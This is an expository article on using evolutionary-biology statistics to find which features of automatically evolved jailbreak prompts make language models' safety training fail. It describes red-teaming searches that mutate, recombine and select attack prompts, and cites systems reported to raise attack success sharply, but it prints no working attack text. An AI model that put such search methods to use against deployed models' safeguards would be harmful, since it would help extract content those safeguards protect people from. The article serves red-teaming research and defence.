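# Tracing the Ancestry of Adversarial Prompts to Find the Features That Cause Safety Failures

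## Evolved attacks, family trees, and the difference between a driver and a passenger

An adversarial prompt is an input that gets a language model to give a harmful answer it should have refused. Developers and researchers search for such prompts to find a model's weak points before others do, a practice called red teaming. Much of this work is now automated. A common kind of program evolves prompts by altering the most successful ones, testing the new versions, and repeating the process with the best of those.

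The successful attacks from such a search share wording, structure and framing inherited from common ancestors, but only some of these shared features help them succeed. Biologists face the same problem with living things and have developed methods based on evolutionary trees to deal with it. The question is whether these methods can also separate the prompt features that make a model's safety training fail from those that were merely inherited alongside them.

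### How a search breeds attacks

The basic set-up has four parts. There is a harmful request, usually from a standard test set; a target model; a prompt meant to get the target to fulfil the request; and a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether it worked. Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRed*, write the judge as a function $J$ that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If $A$ is the attacking system, which turns a request $I$ into a prompt, and $T$ is the target, then the attack success rate over a set of requests $D$ is

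$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim D}\,[\,J(T(A(I)),\, I)\,].$$

In words: the share of attempts in which the target gives the harmful answer it should have refused.

The judge matters more than its modest place in the formula suggests, because its verdict alone guides the search. Yuan and colleagues found that their judge, a language model, agreed with the majority vote of human raters in 88.5% of cases. But it accepted as successes a quarter of the responses that the raters counted as failures. A feature that makes the judge more likely to report success can therefore spread through a search even if it has no effect on the target.

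*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes a typical loop. It begins with 50 prompts, called seeds, drawn from collections of harmful questions. Each seed starts its own line of descent. The target answers every seed, and a moderation model scores each answer between 0 and 1, with a 15% deduction if the answer looks like a refusal. The program then picks two or three prompts as parents, and a second language model writes new prompts from them. The new prompts are answered and scored in the same way, and the cycle repeats until the program has evaluated 2,000 prompts.

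New prompts come from mutation or recombination. A mutation operator is a rule or model that changes one parent prompt to produce a child. Recombination, which computer scientists also call crossover, combines parts of two or more parents into one child. Selection is the choice of which prompts become parents, based on a score called fitness. Shelar and Desell group similar prompts and choose parents group by group, because a search that selects only for the highest score can end up concentrated on a few narrow lineages.

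The early systems GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN and PAIR date from around 2023. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN altered and selected prompts, while PAIR used one language model to revise a prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies. Some 2026 systems evolve whole attack procedures instead. AgenticRed has a language model write several complete attack programs in each generation and keeps only the one with the highest success rate. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) started from 47 existing attack methods in executable form and had an AI agent revise and combine them. Revision raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%, and a coding agent using the evolved methods succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6-Sol, with at most ten queries per request. These newer systems pass down pieces of procedure, such as a search step or a way of encoding the input, rather than pieces of text, and the term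 "feature" covers both.

### A small tree

A phylogeny is a branching tree that shows which items in a set descend from which. Its root is the common ancestor of everything in the tree, and its tips are the items without descendants. A lineage is a single path down the tree, in this case a chain of prompts, each made by altering the one before. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. A simulation can record its phylogeny exactly, while biologists usually have to estimate theirs from genetic sequences (Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson, 2024, *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*). A red-teaming program can also log each prompt's parents, though some programs don't, and some logs are lost.

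In an invented example, a search starts from one seed, a plain harmful request that the target refuses. The mutation operator writes three children. Two of them change a few words and fail. The third happens to both put the request inside a fictional setting and add a formal greeting. The setting gets past the target's refusal, and the greeting has no effect. The third child succeeds, so the search breeds from it. Its four children, each with a small further change, all succeed. Two of those have four children each, and these succeed as well.

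That makes sixteen prompts, thirteen successes and three failures. The greeting and the fictional setting both appear in every success and in no failure. Each therefore looks like a very effective attack feature, and nobody could separate their effects using only the list of prompts and verdicts. Running the search longer would not help, because the next thousand descendants would probably inherit both.

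The fictional setting is a driver feature because removing it makes the attack less successful. The greeting is a passenger feature, common among successful attacks but with no effect on their success. The terms come from cancer research, where passengers can far outnumber drivers. A typical tumour has two to eight driver mutations, according to *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution*, among dozens to hundreds of mutations in all. The ratio may not be similar in prompts, but a paragraph of text has many describable features, and most of them probably don't affect whether the attack succeeds.

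The thirteen successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The setting and the greeting entered the tree together, once, and all later occurrences were copies. Counting many descendants of one event as separate events is called phylogenetic pseudoreplication. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones, and in a family like this one it can be far below thirteen.

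It would help if one of the two features had an independent origin, meaning that it also appeared on a different branch without being inherited from the same ancestor. In nature, for example, Moreno and colleagues cite gene-based trees suggesting that fungal mechanisms for dispersing spores arose several times. If the greeting appeared again among the descendants of a failed child, without the fictional setting, and the prompt still failed, the greeting would look more like a passenger.

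Biologists have used this reasoning on real data. *Selection promotes age-dependent degeneration of the mitochondrial genome* describes individual cells in which two mitochondrial mutations had both reached high levels. In other cells, the suspected driver was again abundant, but the suspected passenger was rare when it occurred without the driver. The inference worked because the two mutations sometimes occurred separately, which never happens with the two features in the invented tree.

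### Hitchhiking

Population geneticists call the spread of a passenger alongside a driver hitchhiking. The classic treatment is *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (Maynard Smith and Haigh, 1974), but the term is older. In *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, Charlesworth (2008) traces it to a 1967 paper by Kojima and Schaffer on a different and now largely forgotten model.

The 1974 model in its simplest form has two neighbouring positions on a chromosome. At one of them a new variant $B$ appears, in a single individual, and gives its carriers a reproductive advantage $s$. At the other position there are two variants, $A$ and $a$, and neither affects reproduction. The first $B$ happens to arise next to an $a$. As $B$ spreads it takes $a$ with it, and $A$ dwindles. Only recombination can rescue $A$, by moving $B$ onto a chromosome that carries $A$. If $c$ is the chance per generation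 that recombination separates the two positions, and $N$ is the population size, then once $B$ has taken over, the fraction of its original frequency that $A$ retains is approximately

$$\frac{c}{s}\,\log N,$$

as long as that number is small. With a million individuals and a 1% advantage, a separation chance of 1 in 100,000 leaves $A$ with about 1.4% of its former share. A chance of 5 in 10,000 leaves it with about half (by the exact calculation; the approximation overshoots here). With no recombination at all, $A$ disappears and the useless $a$ becomes universal.

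The number of passengers therefore depends on the ratio of recombination to selection, with strong selection and rare recombination producing many. Charlesworth notes that the extreme case, with no recombination, matches what bacterial geneticists had already seen in the laboratory and named periodic selection, in which neutral markers suddenly changed in frequency because a favourable mutation had arisen in a cell that carried them. A prompt search that makes each child from a single parent resembles the bacteria, because the child inherits everything from the parent except what the mutation operator changed.

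The formula does not carry over to prompts. Features on a chromosome stay together because they are close together. A language model can rewrite a whole prompt at once, so which features survive together depends more on how the model tends to write than on how far apart they are in the text. The model may drop the greeting in most rewrites, which would make the driver easier to identify, or it may add a greeting to every prompt, which would make the driver harder to identify.

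### The Royal Road experiments

Genetic algorithms are more like prompt searches than chromosomes are. They solve problems by applying mutation, crossover and selection to a population of candidate solutions, and hitchhiking in them was an unwelcome surprise. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) describes a problem that was meant to be easy. Each candidate was a string of 64 ones and zeros, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earned points only when all eight of its digits were ones. In one version, the string earned extra points for completing neighbouring blocks together, first in pairs and then in fours, which was meant to help the search progress towards the full solution.

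The intermediate rewards slowed the search. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm needed 590 generations to find the perfect string with them and 427 without them. Hitchhiking caused the slowdown. A string that completed a pair of blocks scored 32 points, against 8 for a string with a single block, so its copies took over almost the whole population within a few generations. The copies also carried any zeros the string had elsewhere, and they displaced strings that had been making progress on the other blocks.

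*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, a follow-up by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, used a simpler version of the problem, with points for the eight blocks and no bonuses. The genetic algorithm took 61,334 evaluations on average, while a much cruder method, which flips one random digit at a time and keeps the result unless it is worse, took 6,179. The paper attributes at least part of the slowness to hitchhiking, which it says also leaves the algorithm with fewer independent samples. Hitchhiking fell significantly in preliminary runs of a modified design that had stretches of meaningless digits between the blocks, a larger population and slower selection.

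These experiments are unusually clean evidence that hitchhiking happens in artificial selection, because the experimenters wrote the scoring rule and knew how much each digit added to the score. Nobody knows how much each part of a prompt contributes to its success. How often a mechanism is reused is a poor guide, because Ma and colleagues found that the mechanisms reused most often in their evolved attacks were not consistently associated with stronger attacks.

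Under this scoring rule, whether a digit is a driver depends on the rest of its block. In a finished block, all eight ones are drivers, because changing any of them to a zero loses the block's points. In a block with only seven ones, changing one of them to a zero doesn't change the score, so a digit that was a driver in the finished block is now a passenger. Prompts may well behave like this too. If so, whether a fictional setting is a driver can only be answered for a particular prompt.

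### Two meanings of "root feature"

The phrase "root feature" is ambiguous. It can mean a feature of the ancestor at the root of the tree. It can also mean a root cause of the failure, a feature that causes the target to give the harmful answer.

In the invented tree, the seed's topic and language are at the root, and all sixteen prompts may have inherited them, including the three that fail. The fictional setting, which makes the attacks succeed, appears one generation later. Looking only at the clade of successful prompts does not isolate the cause, because the ancestor of that clade has both the setting and the greeting. A feature that is old or at the base of a successful family could therefore be a driver, or a passenger that happened to be in the same prompt.

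The two meanings sometimes coincide. RedDarwin's founders were existing attack methods, many of which already worked part of the time, so its evolved attacks probably inherited something effective from the root. Shelar and Desell's seeds were questions from test collections. If a descendant scores much higher than such a seed, either a change along the branches raised the score or the target's answers varied by chance.

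### The causal question

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it do better on average, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to do better. A standard illustration is a filter with round holes and a batch of marbles in which all the round ones are red. Only red marbles get through, but the filter selects for roundness. Similarly, the evolved prompts show selection of the greeting but not selection for it.

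Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, it cannot be true that natural selection favours one and not the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that there is a fact about which trait is favoured and that experiments can find it. Where two genes always occur together in nature, a geneticist can knock out the first, then the second, then both, and see how the organisms fare. Sober seems clearly right, and the reply applies especially well to prompts because they are easier to edit than an organism's genes.

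A feature of a successful prompt is a driver if removing it, while changing nothing else, would lower the attack success rate with the same target, requests and judge. If the rate would not fall, the feature is a passenger. Either label applies only to that prompt, target and judge. A reversion test is an experiment that removes one inherited feature from a successful attack and measures the success rate again.

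Removing each feature alone can miss a cause of the attack's success. Suppose a prompt has two features and either would be enough to defeat the target. The attack still succeeds when either one is removed, so the test classifies both as passengers, even though removing both would make the attack fail. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Sober mentions it as a reason to be careful with simple "had it not been for" accounts of cause. The remedy is the geneticist's third step, removing both features together.

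A family tree alone cannot show which features cause attacks to succeed, because it does not record what would have happened without them. It may help decide which features to test first, since every reversion test requires queries to the target and a family of successful attacks may share hundreds of features. If the tree shows that one of these features arose on several branches, in otherwise different prompts, and that success rose each time, that is the feature to remove first.

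## Statistical theory: why related attacks are not separate trials

Biologists often test whether two traits are linked by measuring both in many species and calculating a correlation. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, showed that this can produce a strong correlation between traits that are not linked, because related species are not independent evidence. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit the paper with forcing biologists to account for evolutionary trees in their statistics. The argument applies to anything that descends from earlier versions with changes, including prompts.

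### Two clades and a false correlation

In Felsenstein's worst case, one ancestor splits into two lineages, and much later each gives rise to 20 species. Two traits, X and Y, change along every branch without affecting each other. Each trait follows Brownian motion, a random walk in which it is as likely to rise as to fall and the variance of its total change grows in proportion to time.

The two lineages diverge for a long time before they branch again. Suppose one ends up higher on both traits. Its 20 species inherit both high values, so a plot of all 40 species shows two clouds, one at the lower left and one at the upper right. A line fitted to all 40 points slopes upwards, and in Felsenstein's example the slope is statistically significant (P < 0.05), even though neither cloud has a significant slope of its own. The whole correlation comes from the difference between the two lineages'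 averages, and a straight line always fits two points. Felsenstein put the number of independent points closer to 3 than 40.

A rank correlation, which makes fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed, barely helps (P < 0.065). Choosing species at random doesn't help either, because if two species each give rise to 100 near-identical daughter species, a random 50 of the 200 still amount to two species.

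Suppose most descendants of one seed prompt have a formal tone and succeed, while most descendants of another are informal and fail. Tone and success are then strongly correlated across hundreds of prompts, but the evidence is a single comparison between two seeds, which probably differ in many other ways.

### How much evidence a family holds

There is a simple formula for the loss when all families are the same size. Let $n$ be the number of attacks, $m$ the number in each family, and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same family. If $r$ is 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1, they always have the same outcome. The effective sample size is

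$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}.$$

The denominator, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is the factor by which family resemblance increases the variance of the average. The 1 comes from each attack's own variance, and the remaining term comes from its covariance with its $m-1$ relatives.

If 10 seeds each produce 20 attacks and the within-family correlation is 0.5, the denominator is $1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5$, so the 200 attacks carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Breeding more attacks from the same seeds would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 20. Breeding 10 attacks from each of 20 seeds would raise it to about 36 with the same total of 200 attacks.

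The 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 25 attacks in each family and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of attacks. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that correlations in that field mostly lie between 0 and 0.20. Correlations among evolved prompts may well be higher, since a child prompt often repeats most of its parent's text.

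Real families also have nested branches. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, derived the effective sample size for estimating the common ancestor's trait value on any tree. The effective sample size was 5.54 for a tree of 25 plant species and 6.11 for a tree of 49 mammals. Adding tips cannot raise it above a limit set by the number and length of the branches at the root. On both trees, 15 well-chosen species would have been almost as informative as the full set.

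These numbers measure how precisely the data estimate an average. Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, stresses that effective sample size usually depends on what one is estimating. In the example above, the figure of 19 also holds for the effect of a feature that some families have and others lack, but not for a feature that varies within families. Suppose a greeting were added separately to half the attacks in every family. Comparing relatives with and without the greeting would cancel out whatever they share, so the 200 attacks would be as informative about the greeting as 400 unrelated ones.

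Ané proves a similar result for trees. The estimated difference between one clade and everything else remains uncertain however many tips the clade has, while the estimated effect of a trait that keeps changing across the tree becomes steadily more precise. But a greeting that arose once in each family and then passed to half of that family's members has changed only ten times. Bartoszek notes that for features that are either present or absent, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of independent changes.

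### When relatives need no correction

Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, argue that relatedness alone doesn't require a correction for ancestry. Standard regression assumes that the errors are independent, not the data. An error is the part of an outcome that the variables in the regression fail to explain. If related prompts resemble each other only because they share those variables, an ordinary regression is fine. Felsenstein had allowed a similar exception for traits that respond to the environment so fast that ancestry leaves no trace.

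This matters more for prompts than for animals because the target model receives only the text. Two identical prompts with different ancestors have the same chance of success, so ancestry can affect the outcome only through the wording. A regression that included every feature that mattered would not need a family tree. No list of features is that complete, and the correction accounts for the inherited features that the list leaves out, so researchers need the tree more when they have measured fewer features.

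Researchers should check whether errors cluster in families, although Uyeda and colleagues point out that the check nearly always requires a tree. In biology the answer varies. Jhwueng (2013), in *Assessing the Goodness of Fit of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, compared five models on 122 published sets of trait data. Brownian motion on the tree fitted best for 67, and a model with no effect of ancestry fitted best for 36. These were models of single traits, so they don't directly show how often regression errors cluster. Correcting for ancestry can strengthen a relationship as well as weaken it, as Arbuckle (2018) explains in *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods can Provide Important Insights*. It would do so if a feature raised success within every family but was most common in the weakest one.

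### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's own remedy was to analyse differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. Two sister tips share all their history up to their parent, so the difference between them reflects only what happened afterwards. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ as the lengths of the two branches, the method works like this:

1. Take two tips with the same parent and subtract one value from the other.
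2. Divide the difference by $\sqrt{v_1+v_2}$, so that differences built up over long and short periods are on the same scale.
3. Remove the two tips and give their parent an estimated value, which is their average, weighted towards the tip with the shorter branch.
4. Lengthen the branch leading to the parent by $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$, to allow for the error in that estimate, and start again.

For example, suppose prompts A, B and C have success rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, and contain 6, 2 and 1 sentences of fictional setting. A and B are sisters, each 2 units from their parent. The parent is 3 units from the root, and C is 5 units from the root.

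The success rates of A and B differ by 20 percentage points, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 10. Their parent's estimated success rate is 60%, and its branch length increases from 3 to 4. The parent and C differ by 30 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{4+5}$ also gives 10. The same steps for the length of the fictional setting, in sentences, give 2 and 1. The best-fitting line through the origin for these two pairs has a slope of 6, so each extra sentence goes with 6 more points of success. Ordinary regression on the three prompts gives a slope of 7.1.

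A tree with $n$ tips yields $n-1$ contrasts. Felsenstein's worst case has 39, and only one of them spans the old split that produced the false correlation. This usually prevents the split from dominating the result, but Uyeda and colleagues found in simulations that one sufficiently dramatic change can still make the correlation significant. This weakness matters for features that arose only once.

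### Weighting by shared ancestry

Phylogenetic generalised least squares keeps the original observations and changes their weights. The model is an ordinary regression, $Y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, except that the errors $\varepsilon$ have a covariance matrix $V$ that describes the tree. Each entry is the length of the path from the root that two tips have in common. For the three prompts above,

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & 0\\ 3 & 5 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

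because A and B share 3 units of history and C shares none with either. The estimate of the effects is

$$\hat\beta = (X^{\top}V^{-1}X)^{-1}X^{\top}V^{-1}Y.$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $V$ reduces the weight of observations that largely repeat others.

The weights matter most when families differ greatly in size, as they do when a search generates new prompts mainly from its best ones. Suppose one seed has 155 of the 200 descendants, nine others have 5 each, and the within-family correlation is still 0.5. A plain average of the 200 outcomes is then only as reliable as an average of about 3 independent outcomes. With the right weights, the average is as reliable as one of 17 independent outcomes.

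Relatives may resemble each other less than the tree predicts. Pagel's lambda, a number usually between 0 and 1, allows for this by multiplying the off-diagonal entries of the matrix, so the 3s become $3\lambda$. When lambda is 0 and all tips are equally far from the root, the method is ordinary regression. When lambda is 1, the method assumes full Brownian motion and gives the same slope as independent contrasts. Lambda is estimated from the data. A low lambda in a regression on prompt features would suggest that the features account for most of what relatives have in common.

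Cooper, Thomas and FitzJohn (2016), in *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods*, list three main assumptions behind contrasts, which also apply to least squares with the same model: the tree has the right shape, its branch lengths are right, and traits follow Brownian motion. They add that most studies don't report checking them. Recombination breaks the first assumption, because a prompt with two parents doesn't fit on a tree. The matrix approach can be adapted, since a prompt can share some history with each parent. Success rates also fit the third assumption poorly, because Brownian motion has no limits and a prompt that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve.

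### A lineage effect for yes-or-no outcomes

Many searches test each prompt once and record a success or a failure. A logistic mixed model suits this kind of data. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that attack $i$ in family $j$ succeeds, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the attack has a certain feature and 0 if not, then

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{ij} + u_j.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which has no upper or lower limit. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of the feature, and the lineage effect $u_j$ raises or lowers the odds for the whole family. The model treats the lineage effects as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. Arbuckle describes a fuller version in which the random effect is based on the whole tree, so that closely related attacks resemble each other more than distantly related ones.

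Red-teaming researchers already use models of this type, but with groupings other than lineage. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) uses random effects for participant and prompt. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analyses 20,812 pairs of attacks and responses, with random effects for the area of risk, the target model and the template each instruction came from. A shared template is much like a shared seed, so replacing it with a lineage would be a small change.

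Margins of error for related attacks are less reliable when the attacks come from only a few seeds. One simple way to adjust a margin of error is to use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related test questions. Another is to resample whole groups at random, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. But clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Attacks from ten seeds would form only ten groups, which would presumably be worse. When *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods on simulated groups of questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample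 size.

Methods for yes-or-no data can also perform worse than methods for rates. In *Leveraging Comparative Phylogenetics for Evolutionary Medicine*, Mellon, Sterner and colleagues (2025) simulated cancer rates across species and counted how often each method missed a real trend or found a false one. A method that used counts of cases and non-cases was wrong 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.8% and 6.9% for two versions of generalised least squares. The count-based method was not a mixed model, so the comparison is only suggestive. But where queries are cheap, testing each prompt many times and analysing its success rate seems safer.

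None of these models could separate the greeting from the fictional setting in the invented tree, because the two always occur together.

### Prompts whose parents can be tested

A red-teaming log can contain every ancestor's score, whereas biologists usually have to estimate the traits of ancestors. Anyone who still has the prompts and access to the same target can also test them again. Subtracting the parent's success rate from the child's removes the effect of everything the child inherited unchanged, including features that nobody measured. If the only change was the loss of the greeting, the comparison is an unplanned reversion test.

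Biologists have also tried comparing ancestors with descendants, but the approach has a poor reputation. *The Independent Evolution Method Is Not a Viable Phylogenetic Comparative Method* (Griffin and Yapuncich, 2015) explains one reason. A fully branching tree with $n$ tips has $2n-2$ branches, so the approach produces $2n-2$ differences from only $n$ measurements. At most $n-1$ of these differences can be independent, and treating them all as independent produces too many false positives.

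Griffin and Yapuncich also tested whether comparing ancestors with their descendants gives the wrong slope. They simulated 500 pairs of traits on a primate tree and scored each method by comparing its estimated slopes with the true ones, where a perfect method would score 1. Independent contrasts scored 0.98. Ancestor-descendant differences scored 1.03 when a sound method estimated the ancestral values, but 0.78 when the Independent Evolution method did. The bias therefore came from Independent Evolution's poor estimates of the ancestral values, not from comparing ancestors with descendants.

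Prompts with measured parents avoid both problems. The invented tree has sixteen prompts, each with its own measurement, and fifteen parent-child differences. This is an advantage over biology, but the approach has weaknesses.

The most obvious problem is that a child may differ from its parent in several ways. The before-and-after comparison then measures only their combined effect, as it would for the fictional setting and the greeting in the invented tree. A regression across many pairs can separate two changes only if one sometimes occurs without the other, and a language model may tend to make them together.

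Measurement error is a less obvious source of dependence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) emphasises that an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity. If a prompt's true success rate is 50%, an estimate from ten tests has a standard error of 16 percentage points. If the prompt has 20 children, the same error enters all 20 differences between parent and child. When parent and children are measured with equal noise, the errors in any two of those differences have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size formula then applies again, and the 20 differences carry as much information about the average change as 1.9 independent ones would. The remedy is to test the parent more times, because adding children does not reduce the error in the parent's estimate.

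The search then makes the error worse by choosing parents for their high scores. If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested ten times, the best score will average about 79% by luck alone. That prompt's children will average 50% even if the edits do nothing, so the edits will seem to lower the success rate by about 29 points. This is regression to the mean, in which a measurement selected for being extreme tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In a real search, some of the best prompt's lead would be genuine, so the apparent loss would be smaller.

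The opposite bias appears if a researcher looks only at the children that later became parents. The search selected those for high scores too, so the edits that produced them look better than they were. Following the winning lineage from seed to final attack, the natural way to describe a search, therefore exaggerates the value of nearly every step.

One remedy is to test the parent again after the search has chosen it and use only the new results. The other is to compare the children of one parent with each other. If some of them lost the greeting and others kept it, the difference between the two groups doesn't involve the parent's score, so error in that score can't affect it. Felsenstein, who had no measured ancestors to work with, did something close to this with sister species. This comparison requires a log that includes the failed children, and the other edits must not differ systematically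 between the two groups.

### What a branch length could mean for text

Contrasts and generalised least squares both need branch lengths, and there is no obvious way to measure these for text. The number of generations is easy to record and gives every rewrite the same length. The number of changed words distinguishes light edits from heavy ones. Distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, gives less weight to changes that only rephrase.

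None of these quantities exactly matches Felsenstein's definition of branch length, which is the expected variance of change in the trait (here, success). A branch should be long if success tends to change a lot along it, regardless of how much the text changes. For example, adding one word might defeat a refusal, while rewriting a whole paragraph might have no effect.

If the parents' success rates have been measured, a researcher could estimate a branch length for each mutation operator by averaging the squared difference in success between parent and child, then subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. The parents should be chosen at random or retested, because lucky scores would inflate the estimate.

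How much the choice of branch lengths matters will vary. Jhwueng found that where Brownian motion fitted best, random changes to the branch lengths affected the choice of model more than random changes to the trait data did. *Reduced stability of mRNA secondary structure near the translation-initiation site*, a study of viruses, based its branch lengths on the number of taxonomic levels between them. It called these lengths "almost certainly incorrect" but found nearly the same results with and without the correction. That agreement is reassuring for those viruses but is weak evidence about prompts. A sensible check is to repeat an analysis with several definitions of length and distrust any result that appears with only one.

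Felsenstein also passes on a student's suggestion for a method that needs neither branch lengths nor a complete tree. It uses separate pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and checks only whether the two traits differ in the same direction within each pair. This discards at least half the data. For prompts, each pair could be two siblings, one with the greeting and one without, with a different seed for each pair. If the greeting makes no difference and there are no ties, nine or more of ten such pairs will favour the same side only about 2% of the time.

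## Simulation studies: features that arose only once

Independent contrasts and generalised least squares stop a large family from counting as many separate observations, but they can't make up for the lack of replication when a feature arose only once. Maddison and FitzJohn made this point in 2015 about a test that biologists had used for two decades. Several groups have since run simulations to test how far the problem extends and whether a better model would solve it.

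### Darwin's scenario and the unreplicated burst

All mammals produce milk and have a set of small bones in the middle ear, and no other animals have either trait. Both traits arose once, on the branch leading to the mammals, so the match across thousands of species comes from a single coincidence. Maddison and FitzJohn called this pattern Darwin's scenario because Darwin had warned against inferring a connection from it.

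The two traits may also have lasted for separate reasons. *Predicting Functional Gene Links from Phylogenetic-Statistical Analyses of Whole Genomes* describes how two unrelated genes can arise in a common ancestor and how its descendants keep both because each is useful in its own way. In a prompt search, a fictional setting might persist because it works, and a greeting because the language model that rewrites the prompts tends to write politely.

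In the other pattern, the unreplicated burst, one trait arises only once, and the second is gained and lost repeatedly, but only within the clade that has the first. Uyeda and colleagues give the example of middle ear bones, which arose once, and external testes, which various mammals have gained and lost. Anything else peculiar to the clade could explain why the second trait changes only there.

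With prompts, one trait can be a feature of the text and the other can be whether the prompt succeeds. The invented tree then fits Darwin's scenario, because the greeting and success began with the same prompt and all its descendants had both. It would be an unreplicated burst if some of those descendants succeeded and others failed, while no prompt outside the family succeeded. A researcher might mistake hundreds of changes from failure to success, all in prompts with the greeting, for separate confirmations that the greeting causes success, when the fictional setting would explain them equally well.

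### Pagel's test

The test that Maddison and FitzJohn criticised, which Pagel published in 1994, compares two accounts of how a pair of yes-or-no traits changed along a tree. A lineage can have neither trait, only the first, only the second, or both. It gains or loses traits at random, one at a time.

The independent model has four rates, one for gaining and one for losing each trait. The correlated model has eight, because each rate can depend on whether the other trait is present. For example, if fictional settings cause success, failing prompts should become successful at a higher rate in lineages that have such a setting.

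In *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, Boyko and Beaulieu (2023) repeated Maddison and FitzJohn's experiment. They grew random trees of 100 species and picked a clade of 40 to 60 species in each. For Darwin's scenario, they gave both traits to every species in the clade and neither trait to the rest. For the unreplicated burst, they gave the first trait to the whole clade and let the second trait change rapidly and at random within it. They made 100 datasets of each kind.

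They compared the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes each additional parameter by two points. The scores convert into weights that add up to 100%. The correlated model received an average weight of 92.52% in Darwin's scenario and 99.96% in the unreplicated burst. The independent model never scored better, even though one old event was enough to explain the pattern in every dataset.

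Other methods share the weakness to some degree. Gardner and Organ (2021), in *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, found that mixed models suited to yes-or-no outcomes were less prone to the error but still produced it when there were few independent changes.

In *The Community Coevolution Model with Application to the Study of Evolutionary Relationships*, Liu, Kenney and colleagues (2022) tested their own model on 100 simulated trees. It found a significant link both in Darwin's scenario and in pairs of genes that occurred together all over the tree. But the gene pairs scored higher, and their estimated rate of change was about eleven times as high. A strong association with a very low rate of change may therefore come from a single event.

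### Why more descendants make it worse

Uyeda and colleagues worked out why Pagel's test favours a link in Darwin's scenario. Let $t$ be the length of the branch on which both traits arose and $T$ the total length of all branches. Suppose that each trait arises once and is equally likely to do so at any point on the tree. The chance that a given trait arises on that particular branch is $t/T$. If the traits are independent, the chance that both do is $(t/T)^2$. If one always brings the other with it, the chance is just $t/T$. The ratio of the two is

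$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{linked})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{independent})} = \frac{t/T}{(t/T)^2} = \frac{T}{t}.$$

On a tree with 50 equal branches, the pattern is 50 times as likely if the traits are linked as if they are not. If the search then adds descendants until the tree has 100 equal branches, the ratio rises to 100, even though neither trait has changed again. The formula closely matched software output on simulated trees of 20 species, except where its assumption of a single origin was false.

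Uyeda and colleagues don't think the test is entirely unreasonable, because two rare changes on the same branch, with no gains or losses anywhere else, are a coincidence that a link would explain. But the calculation assumes that researchers chose the traits without knowing where they occur. Biologists are often drawn to the traits that define a group, and red-teaming researchers select features in the same way when they list what their successful prompts have in common. Suppose 300 features each arose once, at random, on the tree with 50 equal branches. About six would have arisen on the branch where success began, and each of those six would appear to have 50-to-1 support even if none had any effect.

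The assumption that traits arise separately also fails for prompts. A language model can add a greeting, a fictional setting and a dozen other features in one rewrite, so it is unsurprising when two features appear together. For prompts, $T/t$ probably greatly overstates the evidence.

### One large shift

The problem also affects continuous traits. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two unrelated traits evolving by Brownian motion on a tree like Felsenstein's, with two large clades. They added a sudden jump in both traits on the branch leading to one of the clades, drawing the size of each jump independently. They ran 200 simulations for each size of jump and analyzed the results with independent contrasts. The share of regressions with a significant result rose steeply as the jumps grew relative to the ordinary variation. Clades with a full branching structure gave the same result.

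A single contrast can produce a strong correlation by itself. Suppose 38 of the 39 contrasts on Felsenstein's tree have a typical size of 1 for each trait and show no relationship between the traits, so that their products sum to zero. The remaining contrast, which spans the jump, is 10 for both traits. The correlation across all 39 contrasts is then $100/(38+100)$, or 0.72, which is highly significant.

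Estimating Pagel's lambda from the data does not help, because the regression is vulnerable at both ends of lambda's range. Checking for outlying contrasts helps, and some biologists remove any they find.

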